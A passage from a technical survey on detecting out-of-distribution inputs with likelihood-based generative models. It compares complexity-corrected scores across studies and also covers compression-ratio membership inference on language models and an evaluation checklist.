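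For each training image, Osada and colleagues record the compressed size and the log-density of its latent vector. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these pairs and flag new images whose pair has a low density under the mixture. This way, they don't have to choose in advance how complexity and likelihood should offset each other. An image can be flagged because its likelihood is unusual for its complexity, even if both numbers are ordinary on their own.

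With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.915 on SVHN and between 0.83 and 0.90 on faces, TinyImageNet and three kinds of scene. The results depend on the choice of flow, and with iResNet the AUC was only 0.108 on noise averaged over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Osada and colleagues note that they tested the method only on separating whole data sets, not on finding unfamiliar objects in otherwise similar photographs.

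Kamkari and colleagues pair likelihood with *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of directions in which an image can change without a sharp drop in density. For a flow, they count the directions that the map from latent space to images stretches by more than a set amount. If an image has high density but few such directions, there is little probability near it, as in the earlier example with a thin cluster. They flag an image if its likelihood or its dimension is low.

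The next table compares the AUCs from the two groups. Osada and colleagues' detector appears with PixelCNN++, and all the other tests use flows.

| Test | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Minus compressed size (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Minus compressed size (Osada and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.081 |
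| Damaged-data background (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Damaged-data background (Osada and colleagues) | 0.542 | 0.015 |
| Broad background (Osada and colleagues) | 0.751 | 0.950 |
| Distance from the shell (Osada and colleagues) | 0.479 | 0.976 |
| Complexity and likelihood (Osada and colleagues) | 0.953 | 0.915 |
| Dimension and likelihood (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.936 | 0.987 |

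Many comparisons leave out the right-hand column because plain likelihood already does well there. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that researchers have therefore fit their corrections to the difficult cases in ways that hurt performance on the easy ones.

An operator who has to fix both thresholds beforehand should expect a worse result than the reported AUC. A test with two thresholds has many possible settings for each rate of false alarms, and the reported AUC is computed from the best ones, which can only be identified using the foreign images. This AUC also can't fall below that of likelihood alone, because one possible setting ignores dimension.

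### Finding memorised text

Researchers apply the same correction to language models, but look for suspiciously short codes. In this task, called *membership inference*, they try to find out whether a passage was in the training data. A low loss alone doesn't settle this, because almost any language model gives a low loss to a sentence repeated twenty times. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues proposed dividing the loss by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a general-purpose compressor.

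Forty random decimal digits contain about 133 bits of information, and no compressor can reliably encode them in fewer. If a model gives each digit a probability of 0.99, the string takes about 0.6 bits, which is hard to explain unless the string was in the training data or the prompt. According to *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a low ratio of the model's code length to the compressed length suggests that the model fits the text "better than its complexity warrants". *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) classifies this method as an approximate likelihood ratio with an external reference, which is also how Serrà and colleagues interpret their score for images.

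Carlini and colleagues' formula divides the average loss per token by the compressed size of the whole passage, so the ratio tends to fall as passages get longer, whether or not the model has memorised them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) replaces the average loss with the summed log-probability, so that it compares two total code lengths.

The zlib ratio has performed poorly in recent studies. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), it had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.60 in three experiments, about 0.01 better than the loss alone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new passages, it caught about 2% of training passages. For language models that generate text by diffusion, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs close to 0.5 for the zlib ratio and similar simple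 tests. The ratio may still pick out passages that a model can reproduce word for word, but most training passages affect the model much less.

### Why likelihood fails at detection

Zhang and colleagues attribute the detection failures to the models. They argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, though they admit that nobody can test this assumption. If it holds, a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero, and a simple threshold would catch all of them.

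The error can be tiny on average. Suppose P chooses evenly among a million images and R among 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from P's images to R's, each of R's images becomes slightly more probable than each of P's. The average code length for P's images rises by only 0.0145 bits. Lowering the loss further would therefore not reliably fix detection.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an earlier, one-dimensional example. If we fit a single bell curve to data that cluster on both sides of zero, the fitted density is highest at zero, where there are hardly any data.

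Others think the test measures the wrong thing. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, and Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a model's typical set can differ from its region of highest density, so a threshold can fail even with a perfect model. The 0.9 coin shows that this can happen. But it can happen only if P can produce the foreign inputs, and then no test of single inputs can be perfect.

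Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can detect unusual inputs better even though it fits the data less well. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and fitted a second Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The second model used 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, compared with 3.45 for the first, but had a higher AUC on faces (0.98 versus 0.96).

Kamkari and colleagues doubt that poor fit explains the failure, because their flows gave some foreign images higher likelihoods than the flows' own samples, which a model fits perfectly by definition. They attribute the failure to low-dimensional structure. As in the thin cluster, a region of very high density can contain almost no probability. For foreign images with more dimensions than the training data, an equally high density would give them so much probability that the model would generate them.

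The two accounts are closer than they sound. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, which implies that the model is wrong to give house numbers a high density. Their geometric argument explains why this error involves so little probability mass and why it favours simple images. It doesn't explain why training produces the error, since a low density in those thin regions would also involve little probability mass.

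Better training can help if the designer knows which inputs to exclude. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to assign low likelihood to particular out-of-distribution images while keeping its likelihood for ordinary images high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly criticizes detectors built on classifiers, so switching to classifiers doesn't avoid the dispute.

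### Choosing and checking a test

1. Decide which foreign inputs matter, and collect examples of them. Use some to choose the test and keep others for the final evaluation.
2. Include foreign data that are simpler than the training data, data that are more complex, and data that differ only in content, as CIFAR-100 does from CIFAR-10.
3. Report the AUCs of plain likelihood and of compressed size alone. A complicated score should beat both.
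4. Compare new ordinary images with the training images. The AUC should be close to 0.5, and a higher value means that the test partly detects novelty of the wrong kind.
5. Before subtracting a compressed size, put both code lengths in bits and make sure that they describe the same resized image at the same precision.
6. Set the threshold on ordinary images that the model has not trained on, and report how many foreign images it catches at that threshold.
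7. Work out how many alarms will be correct. If one input in a thousand is foreign, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will be right in fewer than 2% of its alarms.
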